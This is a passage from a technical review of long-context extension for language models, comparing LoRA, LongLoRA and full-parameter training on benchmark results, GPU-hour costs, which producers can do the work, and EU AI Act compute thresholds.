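Most of the evidence in LongLoRA's favour is perplexity, so the value of that evidence depends on how well perplexity predicts task performance. Lu and colleagues found a strong relation between the two, but much of it comes from the contrast between models that work and models that don't. Among the five models with full attention and all weights trained, perplexity and task performance are hardly related. YaRN and position interpolation had almost the same perplexity, but their RULER scores were 21 points apart. The NTK model trained at 64K had slightly higher perplexity and a slightly higher RULER score than the one trained at 32K.

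Other researchers found the same weakness in perplexity within a single training run or recipe. Wang and colleagues observed that perplexity stayed flat during long-context training while RULER scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that perplexity was a poor guide to task scores in their data-mix tests.

A large difference in perplexity is still informative, because a model whose perplexity is higher by 4 predicts ordinary text badly and will probably do badly at everything else. The small gaps in the LongLoRA paper, between 0.04 and 0.19 for the 7B model at 32K, are much less informative. Models with gaps that small could perform equally well or differ by 20 points on RULER.

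Gao and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 70B scores lower than the 8B model on RULER at 128K (75.8 compared with 81.3). It is hard to believe that the smaller model has better long-context ability in general, so a convincing comparison of adapters with full-parameter training would also need HELMET or similar tasks.

### Plain LoRA at 64K

The best recent evidence comes from *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of position encoding. It starts from the observation that attention heads do different jobs. Some always attend to the previous token, and stretching their positions makes them miss it, while others search the whole text and need the stretching. AdaRoPE therefore learns separate rotation speeds for each head or small group of heads, and learns how sharply each head should focus as the text gets longer.

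Two experiments extended the context length of Llama 3 8B from 8K to 64K tokens. The first trained only the rotation speeds and focus settings, about 18,000 numbers in this model, on 100 samples from books, with the rest of the model frozen. The second trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 600 million tokens of books, applying it only to the query and key matrices. This adapter has about 6.8 million weights, less than a thousandth of the number in the model.

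| Llama 3 8B | RULER at 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4 | – | – | – |
| YaRN, no training | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE settings only | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| YaRN and LoRA | 83.3 | 80.2 | 73.8 | 61.6 |
| AdaRoPE and LoRA | 84.0 | 82.9 | 76.0 | 69.1 |

Wang and colleagues raised the score at 64K from 12.8 to 61.6 with an ordinary LoRA adapter, without training the embeddings and normalization layers as LongLoRA does. Plain LoRA can therefore probably extend context, although its perplexities of 11 to 12 in the LongLoRA paper might suggest otherwise. The learning rate may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used 0.0003, fifteen times the rate in the LongLoRA paper, but their base model and rescaling method also differed.

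In the first experiment, adjusting 18,000 numbers recovered most of what LoRA achieved at 64K. This supports Fu and colleagues' hypothesis that models already have much of the ability to use long context and need only a small correction to apply it over longer distances. If so, an adapter's low rank should not be a serious obstacle.

The rescaling method also made a surprisingly large difference. With the same LoRA training budget, replacing YaRN's fixed frequencies with learned ones added 7.5 points at 64K. In Lu and colleagues' study, the choice of rescaling method changed the RULER score of fully trained models by more than 20 points. A comparison of adapters with full-parameter training could easily be misleading if the two used different rescaling methods.

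### What LoRA can learn in general

Research on LoRA for other purposes gives more reason for caution. The best-known study of LoRA in continued pretraining is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues (2024). According to the summary in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), adapters of rank 16 and 64 on Llama 2 7B fell behind full-parameter training in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. The researchers also found that an adapter would need 10 to 100 times the usual rank to capture 90% of the variation in the weight changes produced by full-parameter training.

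The continued pretraining in Biderman and colleagues' study taught the model more about code and mathematics, which is different from extending its context. Learning new facts and skills takes capacity, while the AdaRoPE result suggests that extension itself needs very little. An extension on one to five billion tokens may therefore be within LoRA's capacity, but a stage on 100 billion tokens or more usually serves as general training too, so the study's finding applies to it much more directly.

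In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 research, the basis for Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full-parameter training on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of fine-tuning but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full-parameter training.

The learning rate matters to the dispute over LongLoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) both report that LoRA is more sensitive to its learning rate than full-parameter training. The first adds that the two thin matrices of an adapter train best at different rates. Yet Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues each used 0.00002 for both adapters and full-parameter training, which probably put the adapters at a disadvantage. LongQLoRA used a rate ten times as high and did extend Llama 2 to 8K without training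 the embeddings.

Careful tuning doesn't always close the gap between LoRA and full-parameter training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a 2022 study by a different Chen and colleagues, who used the same procedure for parameter-efficient methods and full-parameter training and repeated each run with 10 to 20 random seeds. On tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, LoRA remained 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind. These were ordinary short tasks, so the result is limited evidence about context extension, though it shows that a small deficit can remain in a fair comparison.

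#### Long inputs in agent training

Two studies of agents and reasoning had opposite results. In one, *TimeWarp* (2026), models learned to carry out tasks on websites, using long records of pages and actions. LoRA did much worse than full-parameter training at every rank tested. The LoRA models finished in fewer steps, partly because they tended to stop early with a wrong result. Long inputs mattered in this setting, since a 4B Qwen3 model generally did poorly when trained on only 4K tokens of context, and the best overall result came with 64K.

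*SRPO* (2026) trains models to reason by letting them reflect on their own attempts. With this method, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full-parameter score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The gap was about half a problem. The paper also cites earlier work in which LoRA lagged by 13% after large-scale supervised training.

Neither study extended a model's context length. *TimeWarp* is more relevant because the model has to act on long inputs, but its training mainly teaches web navigation, and LoRA's deficit may come from learning that skill less well. These results are a reason to test adapter-extended models on demanding long-context tasks, but they don't show how well those models would perform.

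### The missing experiment

No known comparison from 2025 or 2026 trains LoRA and all weights on the same number of tokens, uses full attention for both, and reports RULER or HELMET scores. The *EndPrompt* comparison uses the same number of tokens for both but sparse attention for the adapter. The AdaRoPE study appears to use full attention but has no full-parameter run.

*Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing a comparison with the LoRA run. It extended the same model, Llama 3 8B, to the same 64K context on 650 million tokens from the same book collection, apparently with all weights trained. Its method finds the tokens that matter least for the prediction and weakens their influence during training. The resulting model scored 39.3 on a version of LongBench, compared with 34.6 for another method that gives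 more weight to important tokens. Ordinary training would be the natural counterpart to the LoRA run, but its published average doesn't match the scores it is supposed to summarize. The two papers also differ too much in training and testing for their results to be compared directly.

A proper test would have four main runs: LoRA and full-parameter training, each with full attention and with shifted sparse attention. All four would start from the same model and use the same rescaling, documents and number of tokens. Comparing the two runs with full attention would isolate the effect of the adapter, and the other two would show whether sparse attention separately reduces performance. A fifth run, using LoRA with full attention, could also train the embeddings and normalization layers to test whether this still helps at a suitable learning rate.

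Each run would need its own learning-rate search and repeats with several random seeds, since Jia and colleagues found that chance alone moved HELMET scores by about half a point. Budgets of one, five and 20 billion tokens would show whether LoRA falls behind as the amount of training grows. It would make sense to test at least two architectures, because most existing evidence comes from Llama models, and designs that are harder to extend may need larger changes to their weights. The researchers should test each model before and after the same instruction tuning, because instruction tuning reversed some of the apparent gains in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

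### Loss of short-context ability

Both continued pretraining and adapters can make a model worse at short-context tasks. The table shows results for models tested before and after extension. The tasks differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Model and extension | Short-input test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B to 64K, all weights | Mathematics average | 59.8 | 54.4 |
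| Olmo 3 32B to 64K, all weights | Mathematics average | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B to 64K, all weights (Gao and colleagues) | Five short tasks | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 7B to 32K, all weights, NTK (Lu and colleagues) | Code completion | 68.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 7B to 32K, LongLoRA (Lu and colleagues) | Code completion | 68.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 8B to 64K, YaRN and LoRA (AdaRoPE study) | Seven short tasks | 64.8 | 64.0 |
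| SmolLM2 1.7B to 64K, YaRN and LoRA (AdaRoPE study) | Seven short tasks | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to 80K, LoRA and embeddings | MMLU | 65.9 | 64.4 |

The largest losses are in mathematics and code. Training data probably explains much of this, both in Olmo 3 and in the models of Lu and colleagues, who trained on general text with less than 5% code. In their study, even the otherwise broken LongLoRA model lost no more on code completion than the fully trained models. Most of the adapter runs in the table were tested on general knowledge and common sense, where losses are small with either method, so the table can't show that adapters preserve short-context ability better.

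In the one direct comparison after extension, reported in *EndPrompt*, the LongLoRA model did worse on short tasks than the fully trained model. It averaged 48.6 on four short benchmarks, against 51.0, after both models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The two were nearly equal on general knowledge and common sense, but LongLoRA was 3.3 points behind in school mathematics and 6.1 points behind on a set of programming problems. The doubts about *EndPrompt*'s baselines apply here too. More general evidence would lead one to expect the opposite result. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, LoRA forgets less than full-parameter training, and in instruction tuning its models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining.

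Some of the loss comes from rescaling positions, not from training. In the AdaRoPE study, applying YaRN to Llama 3 8B without any training lowered the average on seven short tasks from 64.8 to 62.5 and the RULER score at 8K from 82.4 to 75.8. LoRA training then raised them to 64.0 and 83.3. The smaller SmolLM2 did not recover in this way, and its RULER score at 8K fell from 48.5 to 33.8 after YaRN and LoRA. Combining LoRA with learned rotation speeds instead raised the score to 51.9.

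A full-parameter extension can also avoid the loss almost entirely. The three UltraLong models of Xu and colleagues averaged 61.0 to 62.5 on standard benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model they extend. On the same tests, the instruction-tuned ProLong model with a 512K context averaged 40.8. ProLong started from a different model and had different instruction tuning, so its low score doesn't show how much the extension reduced its performance.

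One practical advantage of adapters is that the original weights stay frozen, so a developer can load the adapter and the rescaled positions only for inputs that exceed the original context length. Shorter inputs go to the unchanged model, so performance on them does not drop. With LongLoRA, the developer would also have to swap the trained embeddings and normalization layers. A developer can do the same after full-parameter training, but must store two complete models, which takes another 16 GB for an 8B model.

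## What complete runs have cost in GPU-hours and dollars

At a uniform $2 per GPU-hour, published context extensions have cost between about $130 and $240,000. The cheapest run used an adapter and the most expensive trained every weight, but this explains little of the difference, because the expensive run also used a far larger model and hundreds of times as many tokens.

The $2 rate comes from *Olmo 3*, which uses it for the H100, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which uses it for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Rental prices vary. *LongCapHarness* (2026), a paper on long-context reasoning, prices an H100 at $3.85 per hour from the cloud provider Nebius. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how texts about AI affect the models trained on them, assumes $1.75 for a GH200, which combines a GPU of the same generation with a CPU. At the Nebius rate,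 every dollar figure below would nearly double.

### From FLOPs to GPU-hours

Converting compute into GPU-hours takes two more numbers, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieves, called its utilization:

GPU-hours = (token budget × FLOPs per token) / (peak FLOPs per second × utilization × 3,600)

Suppose a developer trains all the weights of the 8B example on 20 billion tokens at 64K. Each token takes 99.5 billion FLOPs by the training formula. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion FLOPs per second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40% utilization, the run takes

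(20 × 10⁹ × 99.5 × 10⁹) / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 1,400 GPU-hours,

or $2,800. Leaving out the input embedding table gives 1,360. A machine with eight H100s would need about a week.

Forty percent of a GPU's peak speed is realistic for a well-tuned run on a model that uses all its weights for every token. The Olmo developers reached 41% to 43% at a context length of 8K. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a speed that works out to about 45% of the H100's peak, mostly on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models can do worse. Evon, one such model for English and eight Indian languages, reached 25% at 8K and 27% at 128K (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*).

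### Why ProLong took longer

The first stage of ProLong was almost exactly the run in this example. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model on 20 billion tokens at 64K, which took 2,200 H100-hours, 57% more than the estimate.

Two corrections explain most of the gap. Gao and colleagues count a billion as 2³⁰, so their 20 billion tokens are really 21.5 billion, which raises the estimate to 1,500 hours. They almost certainly also used activation checkpointing, because the activations of an 8B model at 64K would otherwise be far too large for an 80 GB GPU. Checkpointing requires a second forward pass, which adds a third to the compute and raises the estimate to 2,000 hours. A utilization of 36% instead of 40% would account for the rest. Their speed test supports this total. With full attention on eight H100s, each GPU processed 2,770 tokens per second, which works out to about 2,150 hours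 for the whole stage.

The second stage, at 512K, used the same number of tokens but took 12,200 H100-hours, which is harder to explain. If every sequence had been one long document, the formula would give about 9,300 hours with checkpointing at 40% utilization. But Gao and colleagues masked attention between documents, and in their data recipe only about 23% of the tokens came from 512K documents. Another 40% came from 64K documents and the rest from short text. That mix needs about 165 billion FLOPs per token instead of 460 billion, so the stage should have taken only about 3,300 hours.

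The actual run took almost four times as long, which implies a utilization of about 11%. A likely cause is that GPUs with shorter documents had to wait for those working on 512K documents. Gao and colleagues also had to split the 512K sequences across groups of eight GPUs, which adds communication. The UltraLong runs of Xu and colleagues suggest that length alone doesn't explain the low utilization. They used no document mask, so every GPU had similar work to do. By the same formula, before counting any recomputation, they reached 19% to 31% at lengths of one to four million tokens, compared with 8% for ProLong's second stage.

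The conversion therefore gives a good estimate at 64K if it includes recomputation. At 512K it can be wrong by a factor of four, so a developer would do better to time a few training steps first.

### Real runs at one price

The table below applies the $2 rate to every chip. It includes the overnight LoRA extension of Llama 3 8B Instruct described earlier, and NExtLong, for which *LongCapHarness* cites 64 GPUs running for 15 hours. The Llama 2 runs at 80K and 64K are from *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, with times scaled to five billion tokens. "All" means the run trained every weight.

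| Run | Trained | Chip | Tokens (billions) | Length | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, overnight | Adapter, embeddings | A800 | about 0.3, long examples only | 80K | 64 | $130 |
| Llama 2 7B, LongLoRA | Adapter, embeddings, normalization | A100 | 2.1 | 32K | 197 | $390 |
| Llama 2 7B, LongLoRA's baseline | All | A100 | 2.1 | 32K | 318 | $640 |
| Llama 2 7B | All | A100 | 5 | 80K | 960 | $1,900 |
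| Llama 2 13B | All | A100 | 5 | 64K | 1,248 | $2,500 |
| NExtLong 8B | All | H100 | 4 | 128K | 960 | $1,900 |
| UltraLong 8B | All | H100 | 1 | 1M | 1,280 | $2,600 |
| UltraLong 8B | All | H100 | 1 | 2M | 1,536 | $3,100 |
| UltraLong 8B | All | H100 | 1 | 4M | 3,328 | $6,700 |
| ProLong 8B, first stage | All | H100 | 20 | 64K | 2,200 | $4,400 |
| ProLong 8B, second stage | All | H100 | 20 | 512K | 12,200 | $24,400 |
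| Evon 30B | All | H200 | 100 | 128K | 4,977 | $10,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B | All | H100 | 100 | 64K | at most 24,600 | $49,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | All | H800 | 126 | 32K, then 128K | 119,000 | $238,000 |

An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second, a little less than a third of the H100's, so the 318 A100-hours for Llama 2 7B would be about 100 H100-hours at the same utilization. A100s also tend to rent for less than H100s, so the uniform rate probably overstates the cost of the older runs.

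The 960 GPU-hours for Llama 2 7B at 80K are probably too low. They imply that the A100s ran at 65% of peak speed, counting recomputation, even though Fu and colleagues used activation checkpointing and kept part of the training state in CPU memory, both of which slow training. Their figure for training at 4K, three days for 10 billion tokens, would require about 90% of peak, which is hardly possible. They give these times in whole days, so rounding may explain part of the discrepancy. Using 16 GPUs instead of eight would cut the time for five billion tokens from five days to three and a half, but raise the GPU-hours by 40%, to 1,344.

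Training Evon on 100 billion tokens at 128K took 4,977 GPU-hours, less than half as many as ProLong's second stage, which used a fifth as many tokens. Evon has almost 32 billion weights but uses only 3.3 billion per token, and six of its 52 layers use attention. A token at 128K therefore takes 41 billion FLOPs, compared with 151 billion in the 8B example. The 4,977 hours are allocated cluster time, of which training steps took about 4,230. The remaining time, roughly 15%, presumably went on starting up and saving the model.

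After its low-cost extension, Evon's score for exact retrieval on HELMET fell from 95.9 at 8K to 14.0 at 128K, although its score for learning from examples rose from 59.2 to 81.7. Later instruction training and reinforcement learning raised its average recall from 57.1 to 84.0. Anyone comparing GPU-hours would need to know whether the total includes this later training.

DeepSeek V3's context extension used more than five times as many GPU-hours per token as its pretraining. Its developers trained for 1,000 steps at 32K and another 1,000 at 128K, with about 63 billion tokens in each phase. The extension took about 945,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, compared with 180,000 for pretraining at 4K. The compute formula predicts an increase of only about 3.3 times for the model's 61 layers and 128 unusually wide attention heads. Communication for the longer sequences, or less efficient attention,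 may explain the rest.

### One more day for Olmo 3

Extending the context of Olmo 3 32B took about one day of a 56-day project. The developers ran the 100-billion-token extension once, on 1,024 H100s, and the day includes merging models and evaluating them. A full day on that cluster is 24,576 GPU-hours, or about $49,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the whole project, from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, cost $2.75 million, so the extension accounts for less than 2% of the total.

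The training alone cost between $28,000 and $49,000. The lower figure is based on the 32B model's speed at 8K, which was 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 100 billion tokens take about 14,200 GPU-hours, or $28,000. The extension must have run somewhat slower because its sequences were eight times as long, though sliding windows in three quarters of the layers limited the slowdown.

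DeepSeek V3's context extension took 119,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, a slightly larger share at 4.3%. For a laboratory that pretrains a large model anyway, context extension adds little to the total. The proportion can be much larger for small models. ProLong's developers avoided pretraining by starting from Meta's finished model, but extending it to 512K in two stages still took 14,400 H100-hours. That is almost three quarters of the roughly 20,000 GH200-hours that *Alignment Pretraining* reports for the entire training of a 6.9B model on about 550 billion mostly short-context tokens.

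### The adapter's saving and the token budget

Chen and colleagues found that LongLoRA took 38% fewer GPU-hours than full-parameter training on the same number of tokens at a 32K context length, mostly because of its sparse attention. However, published token budgets differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

DeepSeek V3's extension took about 600 times as many GPU-hours as the LongLoRA run, partly because it processed 60 times as many tokens. LongLoRA's adapter and sparse attention account for a factor of only 1.6. The remaining factor of about six comes from DeepSeek V3's larger model and longer sequences, partly offset by its faster chips.

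To make the comparison cleaner, the next table uses the same model and chip throughout. It gives the calculated cost of training the 8B example at 128K on H100s, assuming 40% utilization and $2 per hour, and excluding any recomputation.

| Tokens (billions) | All weights, full attention | LoRA, full attention | LoRA, LongLoRA's sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $210 | $190 | $80 |
| 5 | $1,060 | $950 | $410 |
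| 20 | $4,200 | $3,800 | $1,600 |
| 100 | $21,200 | $19,000 | $8,100 |
| 800 | $170,000 | $152,000 | $65,000 |

Full-parameter training on five billion tokens costs as much as LoRA on 5.6 billion, or as LoRA with sparse attention on 13 billion. Cutting the training budget from 100 billion tokens to five billion saves far more than keeping the budget and switching to an adapter. A developer can also do both, as in the overnight run. Whether the smaller budget is enough depends on the model and the tasks it must perform on long inputs.

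At five billion tokens, LoRA with full attention saves only about $110 in compute, so its main advantage remains its lower memory use.

### What the price of one run leaves out

The hours in the table of real runs mostly cover successful runs. The DeepSeek figures exclude earlier research and experiments on architecture and data, and the Evon figures exclude discarded runs, retries and comparisons between recipes. Evon's developers discarded one stretch of instruction training because they had split the data incorrectly, then rebuilt the dataset.

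Developing a recipe can cost more than applying it. The comparisons that Gao and colleagues published for ProLong include at least 14 different five-billion-token runs at 64K, excluding most of those that varied the share of long text. At the speed of the first stage, each would have taken about 550 H100-hours. Three more runs of roughly 3,000 hours each tested the RoPE base at 512K. Together these runs come to about 17,000 hours, or $34,000, compared with 14,400 hours for the final model. The 512K tests account for more than half of the 17,000 hours, although their average scores differed by only 0.2 points.

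Searching for a better architecture is more expensive still, because each design has to go through pretraining. Bertsch and colleagues used more than 170,000 GPU-hours to produce OlmPool, or at least $340,000 at the uniform rate. Context extension was a small part of this, taking 260 billion tokens for the 26 main models, compared with 3.64 trillion for pretraining. Other developers can use the results without repeating the search, just as they can use ProLong's recipe, though a laboratory with an unusual architecture may still need its own experiments.

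Evaluation makes up the largest share of the total cost in the smallest runs. *Jet-Long* reports evaluation times for models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. One pass through RULER, using 500 examples per task at seven lengths, took 40 to 96 H100-hours for each combination of model and method. That is $80 to $190, about as much as the whole overnight LoRA run. Answering questions from retrieved passages, one of HELMET's seven categories, took another 8 to 16 H100-hours. A developer who tests several versions of an adapter could easily spend more on evaluation than on training.

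Instruction training after the extension can take anywhere from almost no compute to more than the extension itself. Xu and colleagues needed about half an hour on 256 H100s for each UltraLong model, or about 128 GPU-hours, because they used only 100,000 short examples. Gao and colleagues used one billion tokens for ProLong. Evon's final stage of supervised fine-tuning processed 80.5 billion token positions, including padding, in sequences of 128K, close to the length of the extension run.

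For Olmo 3 32B, supervised fine-tuning alone cost more than the extension. The developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comes to almost 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000, before another 12 hours of evaluation, merging and checks. Reinforcement learning then took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which adds about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000. Most of this work taught the model to reason and follow instructions, so its full cost shouldn't be attributed to context extension. But a developer who starts from a base model and wants a usable assistant has to pay for some version of it.

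## Who can produce long-context models

A producer's hardware decides which models it can extend and by which route. The table gives documented examples for four kinds of producer.

| Producer | Example | Length reached | Routes open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer-size card | Llama 2 7B (LongQLoRA) | 8K | Adapter; all weights only up to about 1B |
| One machine with eight GPUs | Llama 2 7B (Fu and colleagues) | 80K in training, 128K in use | All weights up to about 30B; adapter above that |
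| University or public project with hundreds of GPUs | Lucie-7B; Soofi S, 30B | 32K; 1M | Both |
| Large laboratory | Llama 3.1 405B | 128K | Both |

### One consumer card

Full-parameter training of an 8B model needs 128 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, far more than a consumer card has. A model with one billion weights needs 16 GB, so a 24 GB card can train all of it. For anything much larger, the owner of such a card has to train an adapter on a four-bit copy of the model. LongQLoRA is the clearest example of a context extension on hardware of about this size, although it used a V100, a data-centre card with 32 GB.

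Training time is now a stricter limit than memory. Even the LongQLoRA run, at 131 million tokens, would take a week at the speed Fedosov and colleagues measured on their 16 GB workstation card. A newer card would be several times faster, but training on tens of billions of tokens would still take too long.

The owner may also be unable to test the result. Vollmer compared small base models on a single 16 GB GPU. In that comparison, Llama 3.2 3B has a RULER score at 64K but none at 128K, the length Meta built it for. At 128K, its keys and values alone take about 15 GB, which leaves too little room for the weights.

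### One machine with eight GPUs

Eight GPUs with 80 GB each have 640 GB in total, enough to train a 7B or 8B model with either continued pretraining or adapters. Fu and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on such a machine in about five days, and extending Llama 3 8B to 80K with LoRA took one night. Full-parameter training of a 32B model barely fits, because the weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 512 GB. For a 70B model they take up 1.1 TB, which doesn't fit unless part of it moves to CPU memory. Chen and colleagues used LongLoRA to extend a 70B model to 32K on eight A100s, so at this size whether the run is practical depends on the memory the adapter saves.

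With smaller models, GPU-hours set the limit. According to *Olmo 3*, the 7B model trained at 7,700 tokens per second per H100 at a sequence length of 8K. At that speed, eight H100s would need nine days for its 50-billion-token extension, or about twelve with the extra attention computation at 64K. The same GPUs would need at least 74 days for the 32B model's 100-billion-token extension. ProLong's first stage would take eleven days, and its second stage, at 512K, more than two months.

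Splitting sequences across GPUs takes less engineering than it used to. The Allen Institute has published its training program, OLMo-core, which supports the long-context stage. One machine with eight GPUs matches the smallest unit of the Olmo setup.

A group this small depends on someone else's base model. Pretraining the 7B model in the next example took about 500,000 H100-hours, or about seven years on one eight-GPU machine.

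### A university or public project

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes an open French-English model from the OpenLLM-France community. The company LINAGORA led the work, and the developers trained the model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. To extend the context from 4,096 to 32,000 tokens, they trained on five billion tokens using 128 H100s. They followed Fu and colleagues' recipe, making documents of more than 4,096 tokens ten times as frequent within each source. They divided the model's layers and matrices among groups of 16 GPUs and didn't need to split the sequences.

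Extending the context length lowered Lucie's score on GSM8K from 8.4% to 6.7%. A final training stage on high-quality text, much of it mathematical, then raised it to 23.5%. A project that controls the whole training process can repair such a loss in a later stage. This is harder for someone who extends a finished model without access to its original data.

Lucie's main run processed 3.1 trillion tokens, an average of about 1,700 per second on each H100. Olmo 3 7B processed tokens more than four times as fast on the same type of chip, with sequences twice as long. Lucie's GPU-hour total may include restarts and tests, but the gap suggests that tuning the software can save more GPU-hours than switching to an adapter. At Lucie's average speed, its five-billion-token context extension would have taken about 800 GPU-hours, or roughly 1,200 with the extra compute per token at 32K.

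The German consortium behind Soofi S trained on much longer sequences. Droste and colleagues used up to 512 NVIDIA B200 GPUs for the project and split each million-token sequence across 16 of them. They copied the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged, partly because existing software ran it efficiently. They also trained with NVIDIA's software instead of their own because it already supported the design. Copying a design that others have already extended to long contexts also avoids the risk of discovering after pretraining that a new one extends badly.

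Long documents were harder to find in existing datasets, especially in German. German made up 15.3% of the data pool for the stage before the extension but only 3.5% of the long-context pool (6.7 of 188.5 billion tokens). None of the documents of around 256K tokens were in German. Olmo's pool of scientific PDFs can fill such gaps in English, but a project for another language has to find or translate its own long documents.

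Metis-1.6 shows that one person can do this work, given a cluster. Vollmer built both models alone on AMD MI300A accelerators, and one later training step used 224 parallel processes, normally one per accelerator. However, a small team has fewer people to catch mistakes. During an audit, Vollmer discovered that the training program had used a different optimizer instead of the chosen one for every attention matrix, throughout all 805 billion tokens of pretraining. The error was not visible in the loss curve, and it is unknown whether it harmed the models' long-context performance.

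### A large laboratory

Training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.5 TB of memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state, enough to fill 81 H100s. Meta extended the model's context by training on 800 billion tokens. By the training formula, this took between 2.0 and 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, depending on how many tokens Meta used at each context length. At 40% utilization, that is 1.4 to 2.3 million H100-hours, or four to six months on a cluster of 512 GPUs and at least 20 years on a machine with eight.

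Compute is rarely the main obstacle for a laboratory that trains large models, because extending the context is a small part of its training programme. Documents of the right length can be scarce even for such a laboratory, and strict selection like that of Jia and colleagues discards nearly all of them. A laboratory with a large private library can be that selective and still have enough documents.

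It is hard to tell how much of the leading models' performance comes from such data. Droste and colleagues point out that even most open-weight releases give little more than a total token count, without the data or the recipe.

### Starting from a model that is already long

Most people who want a long-context model no longer need to extend a model's context themselves. Vollmer tested open base models with the same prompts and scoring, and found that several small ones already work at 128K tokens.

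| Base model | Weights (billions) | RULER at 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 8B | 8 | 74.9 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | 68.1 |
| Metis-1.6 Logos | 10.2 | 60.1 |
| Metis-1.6 Praxis | 2.9 | 42.4 |

Some scores in this comparison vary strangely with length (Qwen3.5 9B scores 50.9 at 64K and 91.9 at 128K), so small differences mean little. But a model with fewer than a billion weights scored higher at 128K than either Metis model did after an 18-billion-token extension, and anyone can download that smaller model and run it on a consumer graphics card. The useful task for an individual is therefore usually to fine-tune an existing long-context model on their own documents, and an adapter suits this well.

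Extension still makes sense for developers who can't use those models. The Lucie developers wanted to limit copyrighted material and give French as much weight as English. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues used only openly available data and respected website owners' requests to be left out, even for text collected before the request. Neither project could have met these goals by adopting a model with unknown training data. Developers may also extend a model to go beyond the context length that existing models offer, as with UltraLong.

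Open releases help these developers too. The Allen Institute has published a checkpoint from the end of every training stage, so an outsider can start from the Olmo 3 checkpoint just before context extension and repeat or change only that stage. The long documents, the exact data mix and the code are also available. ProLong's published recipe saves others many trial runs, at least on models with a similar architecture and language.

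### How far the ability has spread

There is a good case that context extension now takes little enough compute to spread widely. A group with one machine can extend a 7B model while training all its weights, and extending Lucie took about a quarter of one percent of the compute used in its main run. Models built on open data can also compete with those of well-funded companies. On HELMET at 64K, Olmo 3 32B scored 43.2, compared with 43.3 for Mistral Small 3.1 24B, 41.7 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 48.6 for Gemma 3 27B. On RULER, which its developers used to tune their recipe, it scored 79.7, while the other three scored between 80.7 and 88.8.

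But the same comparisons also suggest that the strongest long-context models still depend on large budgets, private data and choices made before extension begins. At 64K, Olmo 3 7B scored 19 points lower on RULER than Llama 3.1 8B. After instruction training, Metis-1.6 Logos ranked 24th of 30 models in Vollmer's long-context tests. Bertsch and colleagues found that a difference between architectures persisted after 50 billion tokens of extension, so a developer can't count on a larger extension budget to make up for a poor starting point.

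Nemotron Nano 9B helps reconcile the two views. It came close to Llama 3.1 8B on RULER after a much smaller extension, which a university could afford. But NVIDIA also designed and pretrained the model, which cost far more, so many more organizations can extend a model than can build one that extends well.

### Modified models under European law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as complying with copyright law. According to the European Commission, a language model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOPs. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address whether someone who extends another developer's model also becomes a provider.

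The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The duties then cover only the modification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes a less strict rule. It says that the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, judged case by case, and that using more than a third of the original compute creates a presumption of significant change.

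The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a regulation amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026. The firm also dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later than the Commission does. The later date could be a misprint or refer to a revised version, so anyone close to the threshold should check the current text.

A typical extension is nowhere near one third. By the training formula, Lucie's main run took 43.5 billion FLOPs per token and its extension 65.4 billion:

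main run: 3.1 × 10¹² tokens × 43.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs

extension: 5 × 10⁹ tokens × 65.4 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

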